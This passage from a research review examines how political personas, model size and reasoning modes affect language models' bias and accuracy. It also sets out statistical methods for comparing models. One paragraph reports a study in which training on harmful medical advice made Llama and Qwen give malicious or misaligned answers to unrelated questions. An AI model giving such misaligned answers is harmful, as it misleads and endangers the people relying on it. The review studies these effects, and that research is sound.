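If the gap closes, the model was able to assess the evidence correctly all along, and better wording solves the problem. But if the gap remains, the result is harder to interpret, because the model may have prioritized the persona over the instruction.

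Pate and colleagues tested accuracy instructions on ten models by repeating four studies of motivated reasoning in people. Some prompts asked for an even-handed reading or warned that the reader would have to justify an opinion, while others drew attention to party positions. No model's pattern of answers closely matched the human one. The highest Kendall rank correlation with the human pattern in any study was 0.53, for GPT-4o mini, and the reasoning model o3-mini averaged 0.17. The main tests assigned no persona, and the questions were about support for policies such as fracking, so they had no correct answers.

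*Navigating the digital spectrum* assigned political personas and reminded models that they were completing a political test. Most runs moved slightly toward the centre. Across 48 comparisons, the results divided almost evenly between better persona-following, worse persona-following and no clear change. The reminder also didn't ask models to answer truthfully. Luz de Araujo and colleagues came closer to asking for that when they told models to ignore irrelevant attributes, but none of their personas was political. The missing experiment would combine a partisan persona, an instruction to be accurate and headlines whose truth is known.

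#### Asking again out of role

Asking later in the same conversation is more informative than asking in a new one, because the model must keep or withdraw what it said in character. A new conversation shows only what the model answers without a persona, which an ordinary baseline already measures.

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) describes a related test in which Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 8B played ten real historical figures, such as Charles Darwin, and five invented ones, such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each character, the researchers wrote some false statements that the character would have believed, such as that light travels through an invisible aether, and others that the character would have rejected. They then used truth probes, which are simple classifiers that estimate from a model's internal activity whether it represents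 a statement as true.

A prompt made Llama identify as the character every time but left its internal representation of truth almost unchanged. Further training on 300 answers written in character also had little effect on that representation, moving the character's false beliefs up by only 0.05 on a scale where 0 is a typical false statement and 1 a typical true one. When the researchers inserted one of these beliefs as the trained Llama's own answer and asked whether it was sure, it defended the belief 14 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for statements that are true today and that the character would also have accepted. It often retracted a belief while staying in character.

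Open Character Training, a more intensive method, gave a different result. It trains the model on a written account of the character's values and on self-descriptions in the character's voice. After this training, Llama defended the false beliefs 62 per cent of the time, and the probe scores for those beliefs rose by 0.12. A trained persona can therefore affect the model more deeply than a prompted one.

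These results favour the role-play reading for prompted personas, but with three reservations. The challenge came while the model was still in character, the probes may detect plausibility instead of truth, and the statements concerned settled knowledge, with no new evidence to weigh. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) gives another reason for caution. In its experiments, a Gemma model processed replayed role-play conversations, including one about a chatbot's consciousness. The model's internal representation of generic facts stayed roughly stable, but its representation of questions related to the conversation shifted. A headline that a partisan persona has just discussed is closer to those questions than to a generic fact.

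#### Irrelevant personas

If a model loses accuracy because its persona's favourite colour is blue, it can't be role-playing, since people who like blue have no characteristic answer to a physics question. Luz de Araujo and colleagues found many such losses, so personas cause some real errors, but this doesn't show that partisan errors have the same cause. The disabled persona is also a less clear test than a favourite colour, because a stereotype can suggest a characteristic answer even when the facts don't.

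### The benevolence-bias study

*Analyzing and Correcting Benevolence Bias in Large Language Models* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested models' predictions against real people's answers, a comparison that most persona experiments lack. The researchers took 406 questions from the American National Election Studies, the General Social Survey, the World Values Survey and an international replication of prospect theory, which describes how people choose between risks. They gave models the demographic profiles of real respondents and asked them to answer as those people.

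The researchers ordered the options for each question from least to most benevolent, meaning kinder, safer or more socially approved. They measured the bias as

B = Σ (i/N)(Fᵢ − Gᵢ)

where N is the number of options, i is an option's position in that order, Fᵢ is the share of model answers that chose it and Gᵢ is the share of human answers. Suppose that people divide evenly over four options, while the model's shares are 10, 20, 30 and 40 per cent. The weighted average is 0.625 for people and 0.75 for the model, so B is +0.125. A second measure, the win rate, is the share of comparisons in which the model's answer is more benevolent than the human one, with ties counting as half.

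The average bias was small, at 0.027, with a win rate of 0.527. It was largest for harm aversion (0.066) and for social desirability, the tendency to give answers that make a respondent look good (0.059). All 18 models leaned toward benevolence on social desirability, and 17 did on harm aversion. The average shifts were smaller for prosociality, charitable interpretation of others and optimism about fairness, and almost zero for emotional softening. The manuscript is unfinished. It has placeholders instead of links to the data and code, and its main table has 23 models, but the total given in the text is 18.

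#### Size, instruction tuning and thinking

In the Qwen3 family, the bias rose from close to zero at 0.6 billion parameters to clearly positive at 32 billion, where the scores for the six categories average 0.045. The bias grew fastest for social desirability and fairness optimism, and harm aversion went from slightly below the human level to above it. Qwen2.5 showed a similar trend. The smallest model's near-zero score doesn't prove that it imitated people well, since a model answering almost at random could also land near the human average.

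Most of the bias seems to come from post-training. Li and colleagues compared Qwen2.5 models before and after instruction tuning at five sizes. Tuning raised the bias at four sizes, most at 32 billion parameters, and lowered it slightly at 3 billion. The size trend may therefore reflect how strongly post-training affects large models, and another developer's training could produce a different trend.

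Across all the models, those with higher scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam of knowledge and reasoning, had slightly less bias. Exam scores accounted for only about 16 per cent of the variation in bias. This weak relationship runs against the trend within the Qwen families, so size and general ability should be measured separately here too.

Turning thinking on reduced the bias in GLM-5, Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, though most categories kept a small lean toward benevolence. In Qwen3-14B, the bias fell most where it had been strongest. These are opinion questions, so moving closer to the human answers means better imitation and isn't evidence that thinking made the models better at judging facts.

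#### Playing a person and predicting one

Li and colleagues found that three models were most benevolent when answering as themselves, less so when playing a respondent, and least when predicting which option that respondent would choose. All three sets of answers were more benevolent than those of humans. If role-play were perfectly faithful, playing a person and predicting that person would give the same answers. The difference suggests that the models keep some of their default character when they role-play.

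The researchers found similar evidence when they showed each model its answer and asked whether it reflected the person's background or the model's own preference. Qwen3-32B withdrew its most benevolent answers more often than its other answers, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash became less benevolent in every category without reaching the human level. Some revisions may be sycophancy, since the question implies that something is wrong, but sycophancy alone does not easily explain why the most benevolent answers were revised most.

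Changing the prompt's language to Chinese or varying the randomness of the output did not remove the bias. A correction to the answer probabilities worked better:

P*(a) ∝ P(a | persona) / P(a | neutral)^α

Here P(a | neutral) is the probability of answer a when the prompt says only that the model is a survey respondent, and α sets how much of that default to remove. Suppose a model gives the kinder of two answers a probability of 70 per cent in character and 80 per cent by default. With α = 0.5, the corrected probability is about 54 per cent, and with α = 1 it is 37 per cent. In Qwen3-32B, α near 0.5 brought all six categories close to the human average, while α = 1 pushed several below it. Correcting a population's average doesn't guarantee that the model imitates each person more accurately.

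#### Personas that the models could not play

Li and colleagues then rewrote the personas to be antisocial, selfish and tolerant of harm. The three models gave less benevolent answers on fairness, emotional softening and the interpretation of others. On social desirability, prosociality and harm aversion, however, scores stayed at or above the human average, and the new personas sometimes raised them slightly. On these three measures the models failed to follow the prompt, whereas on the role-play reading, partisan errors come from following it too closely.

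Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Good to be Bad*, found a related limit in fiction. They told models to play 800 characters, divided equally into four moral levels, and had language models grade how well each performance fitted the character's traits. Average scores fell from 3.21 for moral paragons to 3.14 for flawed but good characters, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. The largest drop came between flawed but good characters and egoists, so models already struggle with selfish characters who are not villains. Models often replaced subtle manipulation with crude aggression. Reasoning did not solve the problem, and a model's rank on a general chatbot leaderboard poorly predicted how well it played villains.

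Li and colleagues conclude that aligned models have lost some of their ability to imitate less benevolent people. The models may still have this ability but not show it when prompted. Sturgeon and colleagues trained models on harmful medical advice and then asked them unrelated open-ended questions. Llama 3.3 70B gave malicious or otherwise misaligned answers 6 per cent of the time and Qwen 3 8B 10 per cent, up from zero before the training. Marks and colleagues interpret such results as a sign that the training brings out characters the model had already learned.

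### How a stronger default can hide a persona's effect

A persona's effect could be smaller in a larger model because the model's default character is stronger, even if the model uses evidence no better. To show this, we can take the earlier formula, with its evidence term s and persona push b, and add d, a default push toward verdicts that favour liberals. Pate and colleagues describe a left-leaning default in language models as well known. The net push is then b − d for a conservative persona and b + d for a liberal one. In this invented example, s and b are 1 in both models, and d rises from 0 in the smaller model to 0.8 in the larger one.

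| Model | Persona | Congruent | Incongruent | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | Conservative | 88% | 50% | 38 points |
| Smaller | Liberal | 88% | 50% | 38 points |
| Larger | Conservative | 77% | 69% | 8 points |
| Larger | Liberal | 94% | 31% | 63 points |

Averaged over both personas, the larger model's gap is 36 points, almost the same as before. A researcher who tested only the conservative persona would conclude that the model had nearly overcome its bias.

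Averaging would not help if post-training made the model resist every persona, because b would decrease on both sides. Accuracy without a persona is another check. If the gap shrinks while that accuracy stays the same, the model has probably become less responsive to personas without getting better at reading evidence.

Thinking could have the reverse effect. It weakened the benevolent default in all three models that Li and colleagues tested. If it also weakened a political default, a conservative persona would influence the answer more. In the example, lowering d from 0.8 to 0.2 in the larger model raises the conservative gap from 8 points to 31, with no change in how well the model reads the evidence.

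## How to compare small and large models fairly

The same test results can make a larger model look either more or less biased than a smaller one, depending on how researchers measure bias. In this invented example, both models judge headlines under a partisan persona.

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on congruent items | 70% | 98% |
| Accuracy on incongruent items | 60% | 95% |
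| Congruence gap | 10 points | 3 points |
| Odds ratio | 1.6 | 2.6 |

The larger model looks less biased by the congruence gap but more biased by the odds ratio. The gap falls from 10 points to 3, so amplification is −7 points and the larger model seems to have corrected most of the bias. The odds ratio, which divides the odds of a correct answer on congruent items by the odds on incongruent ones, rises from 1.6 to 2.6. The smaller model's odds are 0.70 / 0.30 = 2.33 and 0.60 / 0.40 = 1.5, and the larger model's are 0.98 / 0.02 = 49 and 0.95 / 0.05 = 19.

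Both calculations are right. Accuracy can't exceed 100 per cent, so a model close to that ceiling has little room for a gap, whereas odds have no upper limit. In the earlier formula, the odds ratio depends only on b, how strongly the persona influences the model, while the gap also depends on s, how strongly the model responds to the evidence itself. The larger model responds much more strongly to the evidence (s rises from 0.63 to 3.42), but the persona also influences it about twice as strongly (b rises from 0.22 to 0.47). If b had stayed at 0.22, the gap would have shrunk to 1.4 points.

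Psychologists know this problem well. *Precise Answers to Vague Questions* (Rohrer and Arslan, 2021) simulated a company mentoring programme that cut the resignation rate from 46.0 to 32.1 per cent among on-site staff and from 4.5 to 1.1 per cent among remote staff. Mentoring helped on-site staff more in percentage points but remote staff more in log-odds.

A ceiling on accuracy can also produce conflicting findings across a field. People often miss a second target that appears shortly after a first, and psychologists disagreed about whether a harder first target makes this worse. *T1 difficulty does not modulate the magnitude of the attentional blink* reports that accuracy converged near 100 per cent in every experiment that found such an effect.

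### When to use each measure

Percentage points are the better measure for deciding which model to use. On 1,000 congruent and 1,000 incongruent headlines like those in the test, the smaller model would make 100 more mistakes on the incongruent ones, and the larger model only 30 more. *Interpretation of interaction* (2007), a statistical review, notes that probabilities may be the better scale in public health.

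The odds ratio is more useful for estimating how strongly a persona affects a model's answers and for predicting its effect on harder material. Suppose each model would get only 70 per cent of a harder batch of headlines right without a persona. If b stays the same, the smaller model's gap will be about 9 points and the larger model's about 20. A 3-point gap on easy headlines would then be a poor guide to how the larger model handles a confusing news story. This prediction assumes that the persona's effect on the odds is the same at every level of difficulty, which researchers would need to test.

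The odds ratio is also unstable when accuracy is close to 100%. With 100 items of each kind, the larger model makes two mistakes on the congruent items and five on the incongruent ones. One more mistake on a congruent item would cut its odds ratio from 2.6 to 1.7. Publishing all four accuracies is safest, because readers can then calculate either measure.

If a larger model does better than a smaller one on congruent items and worse on incongruent ones, its gap is wider on any reasonable scale. The left-wing characters in the partisan moderation experiment show this pattern, which a ceiling can't explain. According to the detection rates that Civelli and colleagues report, the larger Llama model playing these characters caught more abuse of liberals than the smaller one did, and less abuse of conservatives.

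### Matching items by difficulty

Researchers can avoid much of the problem by choosing items for each model so that baseline accuracy is similar across models. They could ask each model about every candidate headline 20 times without a persona, then keep the headlines that it classifies correctly 60 to 80 per cent of the time. The larger model would be tested on harder headlines. In that accuracy range, percentage points and log-odds usually lead to similar conclusions.

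Matching the models' average accuracy isn't enough. A model that always gets 70 headlines right and another 30 wrong averages 70 per cent, but it may have no borderline headlines on which a persona could change its answer. The persona test also needs a fresh set of answers, because some headlines will fall in the chosen accuracy range by luck. Even then, the two models are judging different headlines, so differences in topic could affect the comparison.

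*Evaluating Implicit Biases in LLM Reasoning through Logic Grid Puzzles* (Jahara, Dredze and Levy, 2025) shows how much difficulty can matter, although it gives identities to people in the puzzles, not to the model. Each puzzle provides clues for matching people to jobs, foods or other attributes. The researchers wrote three versions with the same logical structure: one whose solution fits gender stereotypes, one that reverses them, and a neutral one with placeholders instead of names. They counted how many swaps it would take to correct the model's answers.

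In the simplest puzzles, with two people and three categories, reversing the stereotype added 0.32 swaps in the stereotyped category for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.17 for Llama-3.1-70B. In the hardest, with four people and four categories, it added 0.29 for the 8B model and 0.32 for the 70B model. A researcher who used only the simplest puzzles would conclude that size reduces the bias, but that reduction doesn't appear in the hardest puzzles.

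Performance on the neutral puzzles can be used to roughly match difficulty for the two models. The 8B model needed 0.42 swaps on the simplest neutral puzzles, and the 70B model needed 0.44 on those with a fourth category. At those settings, reversing the stereotype added 0.32 swaps for the 8B model and 0.23 for the 70B model. The larger model was still less biased, but its advantage was only about 60 per cent as large as when both models solved identical puzzles.

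### Differences other than size

Pooling models from different families can make a trend appear reversed. Suppose one family has models of 3 and 8 billion parameters with bias gaps of 12 and 14 points, and another has models of 30 and 70 billion with gaps of 5 and 7. The larger model is more biased in both families, yet a line through all four models would show bias falling with size. Researchers should therefore calculate the change within each family before averaging. Post-training may still vary between sizes in one family, so it helps to test each size before and after instruction tuning, as Li and colleagues did for benevolence bias.

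Another problem with comparing a newer model with an older one, such as GPT-4-Turbo with ChatGPT-3.5, is that the newer one may have been trained on the test items. It could then repeat a published fact-check, and its gap would shrink without any improvement in judgment. Using headlines published after both models finished training would avoid this, as would using newly generated puzzles like those of Jahara and colleagues.

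Selecting personas separately for each model, as Civelli and colleagues did, can also exaggerate the effect of size. Researchers can check for this by having each model also play the personas chosen for the other. If the larger model's gap shrinks when it plays the smaller model's personas, the selection explains part of the difference.

Refusals can create a gap in accuracy between congruent and incongruent headlines even when a model's verdicts are unbiased. Suppose a small model is right about 80 per cent of the headlines it judges, whichever side they favour, but declines to judge 2 per cent of congruent headlines and 10 per cent of incongruent ones. If refusals count as errors, it scores 78.4 and 72 per cent, a gap of 6.4 points. A larger model that answered everything with the same accuracy would seem to have corrected a bias. Unequal reasoning budgets can have a similar effect if one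 model more often reaches its token limit before it answers.

Excluding refusals is also risky, because a model may refuse the items it would have got wrong. Refusal rates can depend on both the model and the identity. When Jahara and colleagues asked direct questions about gender stereotypes, such as who is eating the steak, Gemini 1.5 Pro refused 96 per cent of the time for men and 86 per cent for women. Llama-3.1-70B refused 81 and 76 per cent of the time, respectively. Reporting refusals separately for congruent and incongruent items, alongside the gap on answered items, would let readers see both effects.

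A small model may also have no gap because it ignores the persona. Researchers can check by asking it opinion questions under a conservative persona and a liberal one. If its answers are the same under both, its even-handed verdicts on headlines are no evidence that it can resist a persona. Whether to exclude such a model depends on the purpose of the comparison. A developer who plans to replace it with a large model under the same persona should include it, because the verdicts will become more partisan whatever the reason. Researchers studying whether capability changes how a model judges evidence in character should compare only models whose answers change with the persona.

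### How many items a comparison needs

A difference between two gaps is much harder to detect than a difference between two accuracies, because it combines the random error of four measurements. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of questions needed to compare two models. Adapted to a difference between gaps, it becomes:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V / A²

Here n is the number of items in each cell, where a cell is one model's answers to either congruent or incongruent items. A is the amplification that the experiment should be able to detect, and V is the sum of the variances of single answers in the four cells. The value 1.96 sets the false-positive rate at 5 per cent, and 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect. For answers that are either right or wrong, the variance is p(1 − p), where p is accuracy. At 70 per cent accuracy it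 is 0.21, so V is 0.84 for four independent cells. To detect a difference of 5 points:

n = 7.84 × 0.84 / 0.05² ≈ 2,600

This means about 10,500 headlines if each cell has its own. Detecting a single gap of 5 points would take half as many per cell, and detecting a difference of 2.5 points between gaps would take four times as many. The 132 partisan headlines that He and colleagues assembled would give each model 66 congruent and 66 incongruent items under one persona. By the same formula, an experiment of that size could reliably detect a difference between gaps only if it were about 32 points or more.

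#### Asking the same questions again

Repeating a small set of headlines doesn't solve the problem. An accuracy score varies partly because a model may answer the same headline differently each time, and partly because a different sample of headlines might be easier or harder. Repetition reduces only the first kind of variation. In one of Miller's examples, differences between questions account for a third of the variance. With that split, asking about 100 headlines 26 times each would also give 2,600 answers per cell, but the smallest difference between gaps that the experiment could reliably detect would be about 15 points instead of 5.

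A researcher who treated those answers as 2,600 independent items would underestimate the error by a factor of three. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing models, warns against this mistake. Related items cause the same problem. Miller found that the standard error on a reading test tripled when he treated questions about the same passage as a cluster. Headlines about one scandal would also form a cluster, as would paraphrases of one headline. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) handles paraphrases by resampling whole questions when it estimates error. Similarly, the 400 characters who judged political abuse for Civelli and colleagues made about 275,000 judgments per model, but of only 688 posts.

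#### Using each item in every cell

Pairing reduces the number of items much more effectively. Both models judge every headline under two opposed personas, so each headline appears in all four cells. The researcher calculates amplification for each headline and then averages the results. A headline that is hard for one of the models tends to lower that model's accuracy under both personas, so much of its difficulty cancels out. The variance becomes:

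V = ω² + 4 × 0.14 / K

where ω² measures how much the true amplification varies between headlines, 0.14 is the variance from inconsistent answers in the example above, and K is the number of times each model judges each headline under each persona. If ω² is 0.02, an invented value that a pilot study would need to estimate, the experiment needs about 1,800 headlines when K is 1 and 240 when K is 10. Even with unlimited repetition, it would need more than 60.

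Repeating each question therefore helps more in a paired design, which explains two findings that seem to conflict. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) found that when two models answer the same questions, inconsistency in their answers from one run to the next usually adds more noise than the choice of questions. On a set of 164 programming problems, pairing the models and averaging over repeated answers cut the smallest detectable difference from 11 points to between 2 and 4. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) found that differences between questions accounted for about 80 per cent of the variance on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Asking each question three times, instead of spending the same budget on new questions and wordings, made the error 1.6 to 2.4 times as large. Messing was estimating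 accuracy itself rather than the difference between two models, so the difficulty of the questions did not cancel out.

Repeating a question may be unnecessary when a model answers with a single word. Miller recommends reading the probability the model gives to the correct answer, which removes all the noise from inconsistent answers. This doesn't work for a model that reasons first, because the probability then depends on its reasoning, which can vary from run to run.

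Adding test items also can't remove the error that comes from testing only one persona prompt. In simulations, Messing found that error estimates that ignore the choice of prompt become more misleading as items are added, because the estimated error shrinks while the effect of the wording stays the same. Wording made little difference on MMLU, where accuracy was between 83.9 and 85.3 per cent across four prompts. Persona instructions can matter far more, as Gupta and colleagues found with the disabled persona, so a fair comparison of two models should use several wordings of each persona.

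## What changes when the same model reasons before answering

Turning thinking on or off leaves a model's parameters unchanged, so comparing the two settings is the cleanest test of whether reasoning before an answer affects the congruence gap. The comparison does not test the effect of reasoning training, which changed the parameters beforehand and so affects both settings.

This invented example separates the two effects.

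| Version of the model | Thinking | Congruence gap |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | none | 20 points |
| After reasoning training | off | 12 points |
| After reasoning training | on | 15 points |

Reasoning training lowers the gap from 20 points to 12 even when the model answers straight away. Turning thinking on then raises it to 15, for a net drop of 5 points. A researcher with access only to the finished model would measure the 3-point rise and might conclude that reasoning makes models more biased, although this model is less biased than it was before the training.

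To measure the effect of reasoning training, researchers need the version of the model from just before that training. Some instead compare two related models from the same developer, only one of which had reasoning training. A difference between them could come from reasoning before answering, from the reasoning training, or from other training that only one of them received.

None of the five studies below directly tests persona-driven bias. A direct test would assign opposed political personas, compare the same model with thinking on and off, and use questions with a correct answer. The study of simulated survey respondents comes closest because it assigns a persona throughout.

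### Simulated survey respondents

In *Synthetic Personalities*, Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) built personas from 500 participants in the German Socio-Economic Panel, a long-running national survey. Three open-weight models answered 183 questions as each participant, and the researchers compared the models' answers with the participants' real answers. The smallest personas contained 38 basic facts about topics such as work and education, and the largest added 728 other survey answers. The models received this information either as a written summary or as the original questions and answers.

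The researchers used two main scores. Accuracy measures how close each answer is to the person's real one, so answering 6 for someone who chose 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 scores 83 per cent. Correlation measures whether the model gives higher answers for the people who gave higher ones. Correlation can rise while accuracy stays the same. If three people answer 2, 4 and 6 on that scale, a model that answers 4 for all of them has an accuracy of 78 per cent and a correlation of zero, because it treats them as identical. A model that answers 4, 5 and 7 has the same accuracy but a correlation of 0.98.

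Reasoning before answering changed average accuracy by no more than 2 points in any model, but raised correlation by 0.073 in Qwen 3 and 0.036 in Gemma 4. Ministral 3 showed no reliable change. Accuracy may have changed little because many questions have one very common answer. Qwen 3 scored about 65 per cent even with no information about the person.

The highest correlation in the study was 0.590, for Qwen 3 with thinking and the full set of questions and answers, compared with 0.504 without thinking. However, these figures came from two separate Qwen models, one of which the developer had trained for reasoning. The same is true of the Ministral results. Only Gemma 4 had the same parameters with and without thinking, because the researchers switched its thinking on with a prompt template. The table shows its results with all the available information.

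| Form of the persona | Accuracy, thinking off | Accuracy, thinking on | Correlation, thinking off | Correlation, thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written summary | 72.5% | 70.3% | 0.446 | 0.532 |
| Questions and answers | 77.3% | 78.8% | 0.491 | 0.502 |

Kinzinger and Hartmann tested personas with five amounts of information, each written both as a summary and as questions and answers. In Gemma 4, thinking raised correlation in nine of these ten settings. The exception was a summary of only the basic facts, where correlation fell from 0.329 to 0.278. An instruction such as "you are a conservative voter" contains even less information than that summary, so the benefit for detailed personas may not extend to political labels. Thinking lowered accuracy in all five summary settings but raised it in four of the five question-and-answer settings.

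Thinking also made the answers of Gemma's simulated people more varied, raising their spread from 83 to 93 per cent of the spread among real people. Kinzinger and Hartmann suggest that the model uses the extra text to weigh details of a persona against each other. Thinking similarly moved simulated respondents closer to real ones in the benevolence-bias study by Li and colleagues.

If thinking makes a model respond more strongly to its persona, it could also make a partisan persona more partisan. This would raise b, the persona's influence on the verdict in the earlier formula. This survey can't show whether that happens, because its questions concern the participant's own job, home, family and attitudes. The persona is relevant to the correct answers, so a good model should use it. Kinzinger and Hartmann leave the effect of personas on reasoning errors to later research.

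### Estimates of a group's opinion

Reasoning can also make a model represent people less accurately. *From Fallback to Frontline* (Amin, Tian and colleagues, 2026) asked models what percentage of women, men or non-binary people would find an online comment toxic. The models had no assigned persona and only had to predict the group's opinion. For 120 comments, the researchers collected or reused ratings from members of each group to determine the true percentages.

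They separated two kinds of error in a single estimate:

mean squared error = μ² + V

Here μ is the model's average error, and V is the variance of its answers across repeated runs of the same question. Averaging those answers reduces V but does not change μ.

The researchers compared four models' estimates for non-binary people with reasoning on and off, and found that reasoning tended to move μ, the average estimate, further from the truth. They call the main cause criterion drift, in which the model judges whether a comment is toxic instead of estimating how many people would call it toxic. Suppose that 60 per cent of non-binary people would find a certain insult toxic. A model that answers straight away might estimate 65 per cent. With reasoning on, it might go through a list of definitions, decide that the comment is an insult and therefore toxic, and answer 90 per cent. The standard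 prompt may have encouraged this drift, because it included definitions of toxic language and of five levels of toxicity.

Whether such a shift helps depends on the model's initial error. If a model's estimates are 5 points too low and reasoning adds 8, they end up 3 points too high, and μ² falls from 25 to 9. If they start 5 points too high, they end up 13 points too high, and μ² rises from 25 to 169. The same shift can therefore improve one model and harm another, which fits the differences between models that Amin and colleagues found.

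The experiment has two technical weaknesses. The GPT models ran at a low temperature, which limits randomness, when reasoning was off, but the developer's software chose the temperature when reasoning was on. Turning reasoning on therefore changed the temperature too, which probably affected V more than μ. Also, only about 15 non-binary people rated each comment, compared with about 55 women and 54 men, so the percentage used as the true value for non-binary people could easily be off by 13 points on a single comment. Much of that error should cancel out across 120 comments.

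Criterion drift would make a model worse at predicting a group's opinion, but could make it less biased when playing a member of that group. A model judging whether a headline is true should apply a standard of evidence, whatever conservatives or liberals would think of the headline. If reasoning shifts the model's attention from the group to that standard, the congruence gap should shrink.

This seems to conflict with the survey results, where thinking made simulated people more distinct. The prompts may explain the difference. Kinzinger and Hartmann gave the models hundreds of details about a person and asked about that person's life, while Amin and colleagues gave them the name of a group and a set of definitions. Thinking may increase the influence of whichever material offers more to reason about. If so, the evidence would influence the model more when the prompt pairs a short political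 label with a detailed news story, and the persona would influence it more when the prompt pairs a long political biography with a short headline.

### Replications of motivated-reasoning experiments

Pate and colleagues come closer to the political question, but most of their comparisons can't isolate the effect of reasoning because they pair different models, usually from different generations. For example, they ran Mistral Small 4, which has adjustable reasoning, at the high setting, but compared it with the older Mixtral 8x7B rather than with the same model at a lower setting.

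Of the four original experiments, one covered a 2007 energy law, one covered fracking and carbon nanotubes, one covered oil drilling and an immigration bill, and one covered tax cuts and an education bill. The models read the same material as the human participants, including the cues meant to affect motivation, and gave at least 44 responses to each version, unless they declined to answer.

Many did decline, and only three of the ten models answered often enough to be analyzed in all four experiments. The researchers counted 11 cases of frequent non-response among reasoning models and 7 among the others. Some of these may have been failures to finish rather than refusals. In early tests, reasoning models often gave no answer within 1,000 tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes, so the researchers raised those models' limit to 2,000.

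#### Asking a model to explain itself

In an additional test that kept the model the same, the researchers asked the five non-reasoning models to give their reasoning before answering, the kind of prompt that reduced conformity in the experiment by Soffer and colleagues. Eleven combinations of model and experiment have results with and without this request. With it, the correlation with the human pattern fell in six, rose in three and stayed practically the same in two. GPT-4o mini's correlation fell from 0.50 to 0.09 in the experiment on fracking and nanotubes. Explaining their reasoning generally did not make the models react to the cues more as people do.

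Reasoning before answering made the models' opinions more consistent with their own ratings of the arguments. In two of the experiments, the models also rated the arguments for and against each policy. The correlation between those ratings and the models' support for the policy rose in six of seven comparisons. For GPT-4o mini, it rose from 0.39 to 0.65 in the experiment on taxes and education, compared with 0.90 for people.

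This kind of consistency between a model's ratings of arguments and its verdict should reduce the bias from a partisan persona if the persona has little effect on the ratings. But if the persona leads the model to overrate arguments that favor its side, the verdict will reflect those distorted ratings more closely.

#### Adding political identities

In another test, the researchers gave the models personas that specified party affiliation, ideology, age, race, income and several other characteristics. They matched the personas to the people in the experiment on fracking and nanotubes, and raised the token limit for reasoning models to 4,000. They chose this experiment partly because two model families had usable results for both a reasoning and a non-reasoning model.

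The personas changed the models' answers but didn't reproduce the human pattern. Every correlation with that pattern was below 0.24, and none was statistically significant. This is evidence against the simple prediction that a model with a party identity will react to political cues as people do. It is weaker evidence about partisan bias, because the researchers averaged support over a simulated population that included both parties. Republican and Democratic personas could have moved in opposite directions without much effect on the average. The reported result also summarises the reasoning and non-reasoning models together.

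### Moral judgments about different people

Thinking may help a model ignore an irrelevant identity when that identity belongs to someone in the scenario. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* tested five large models on 100 moral scenarios, three times with thinking and three times without. Ten of the scenarios came in three versions that differed only in a characteristic such as a person's nationality, race, age or occupation. A scenario counted as inconsistent if its three versions did not all receive the same verdict.

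Thinking reduced the number of inconsistent scenarios in three models and increased it in none. The number fell from three to one in DeepSeek-V3.1 and from two to one in GPT-5.5, and it also fell in Qwen3.5-397B. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash each had one inconsistent scenario with and without thinking.

These changes are too small to support strong conclusions. If only two of DeepSeek's scenarios changed, they would move in the same direction half the time by chance. The measure also doesn't show whom the inconsistent verdicts favoured, or whether a model became more consistent by treating everyone fairly or harshly.

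Thinking rarely changed a model's majority verdict across all 100 scenarios. It did so in 1 per cent of scenarios for Claude and Gemini, 6 per cent for GPT-5.5, 8 per cent for DeepSeek and 9 per cent for Qwen. The ethical theory given as the basis for the verdict changed more often than the verdict for all five models, and in 19 per cent of scenarios for DeepSeek. A change in the stated theory is therefore poor evidence that thinking has changed the verdict.

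Across all scenarios, the five models agreed with each other almost equally with and without reasoning. Reasoning seemed to increase agreement on the 21 scenarios where at least one model had disagreed without it, with the average number of agreeing pairs of models rising from 5.4 to 6.7 out of 10. But this increase was no longer significant after correcting for the number of tests in the study. Some increase was also likely even if reasoning had no effect, because scenarios chosen for their disagreement tend to show less of it when the models answer again.

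Ignoring a detail about a patient or a defendant is also easier than resisting an assigned persona, because a persona is an instruction about how to judge the whole case rather than one fact in it.

### Requested and actual reasoning length

The moral judgment study asked each model for light or moderate reasoning, but Claude wrote an average of 33 tokens and Qwen wrote 2,639. The "off" setting also differed between models, because Gemini's thinking could only be reduced to a minimum. Comparisons between these models therefore mix the effect of turning thinking on with the effect of how much each model thinks.

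*The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) shows that researchers can't assume a model follows a requested limit either. Kraishan gave seven models from four families 30 decision scenarios that test six cognitive biases, such as anchoring, the tendency for an irrelevant number to influence an estimate. Each scenario had two versions with the same relevant information, but only one contained the detail meant to cause the bias. The models had no assigned persona and answered each version ten times at each limit, for 12,350 calls in total.

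The table shows how many reasoning tokens four of the models used on average.

| Model | Limit of 0 | Limit of 1,024 | Limit of 4,096 | Limit of 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 437 | 575 | 620 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0 | 116 | 118 | 118 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,188 | 1,555 | 1,605 | 1,617 |
| Qwen3 | 1,074 | 1,321 | 1,440 | 1,436 |

Claude stayed within its limits but never came close to the larger ones. For GPT-5.1, the service that carried the requests converted all three positive limits into effectively one level of effort, so its reasoning barely changed even though the requested limits differed by up to eight times. DeepSeek-R1 and the Qwen3 thinking model could not turn thinking off, and they exceeded the 1,024-token limit in 79 and 52 per cent of calls respectively.

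#### Whether longer reasoning reduced the biases

Kraishan measured each bias with a score between −1 and 1:

s = k(μₜ − μ꜀) / (n − 1)

Here μₜ is the average answer when the biasing detail is present, μ꜀ is the average when it is absent, and n is the number of points on the answer scale. The value of k is 1 or −1, chosen so that s is positive when the model shifts in the direction expected of people. If an irrelevant high number moves the average answer from 5 to 7 on an 11-point scale, s is 2/10 = 0.2. The absolute value of s is the size of the effect regardless of direction.

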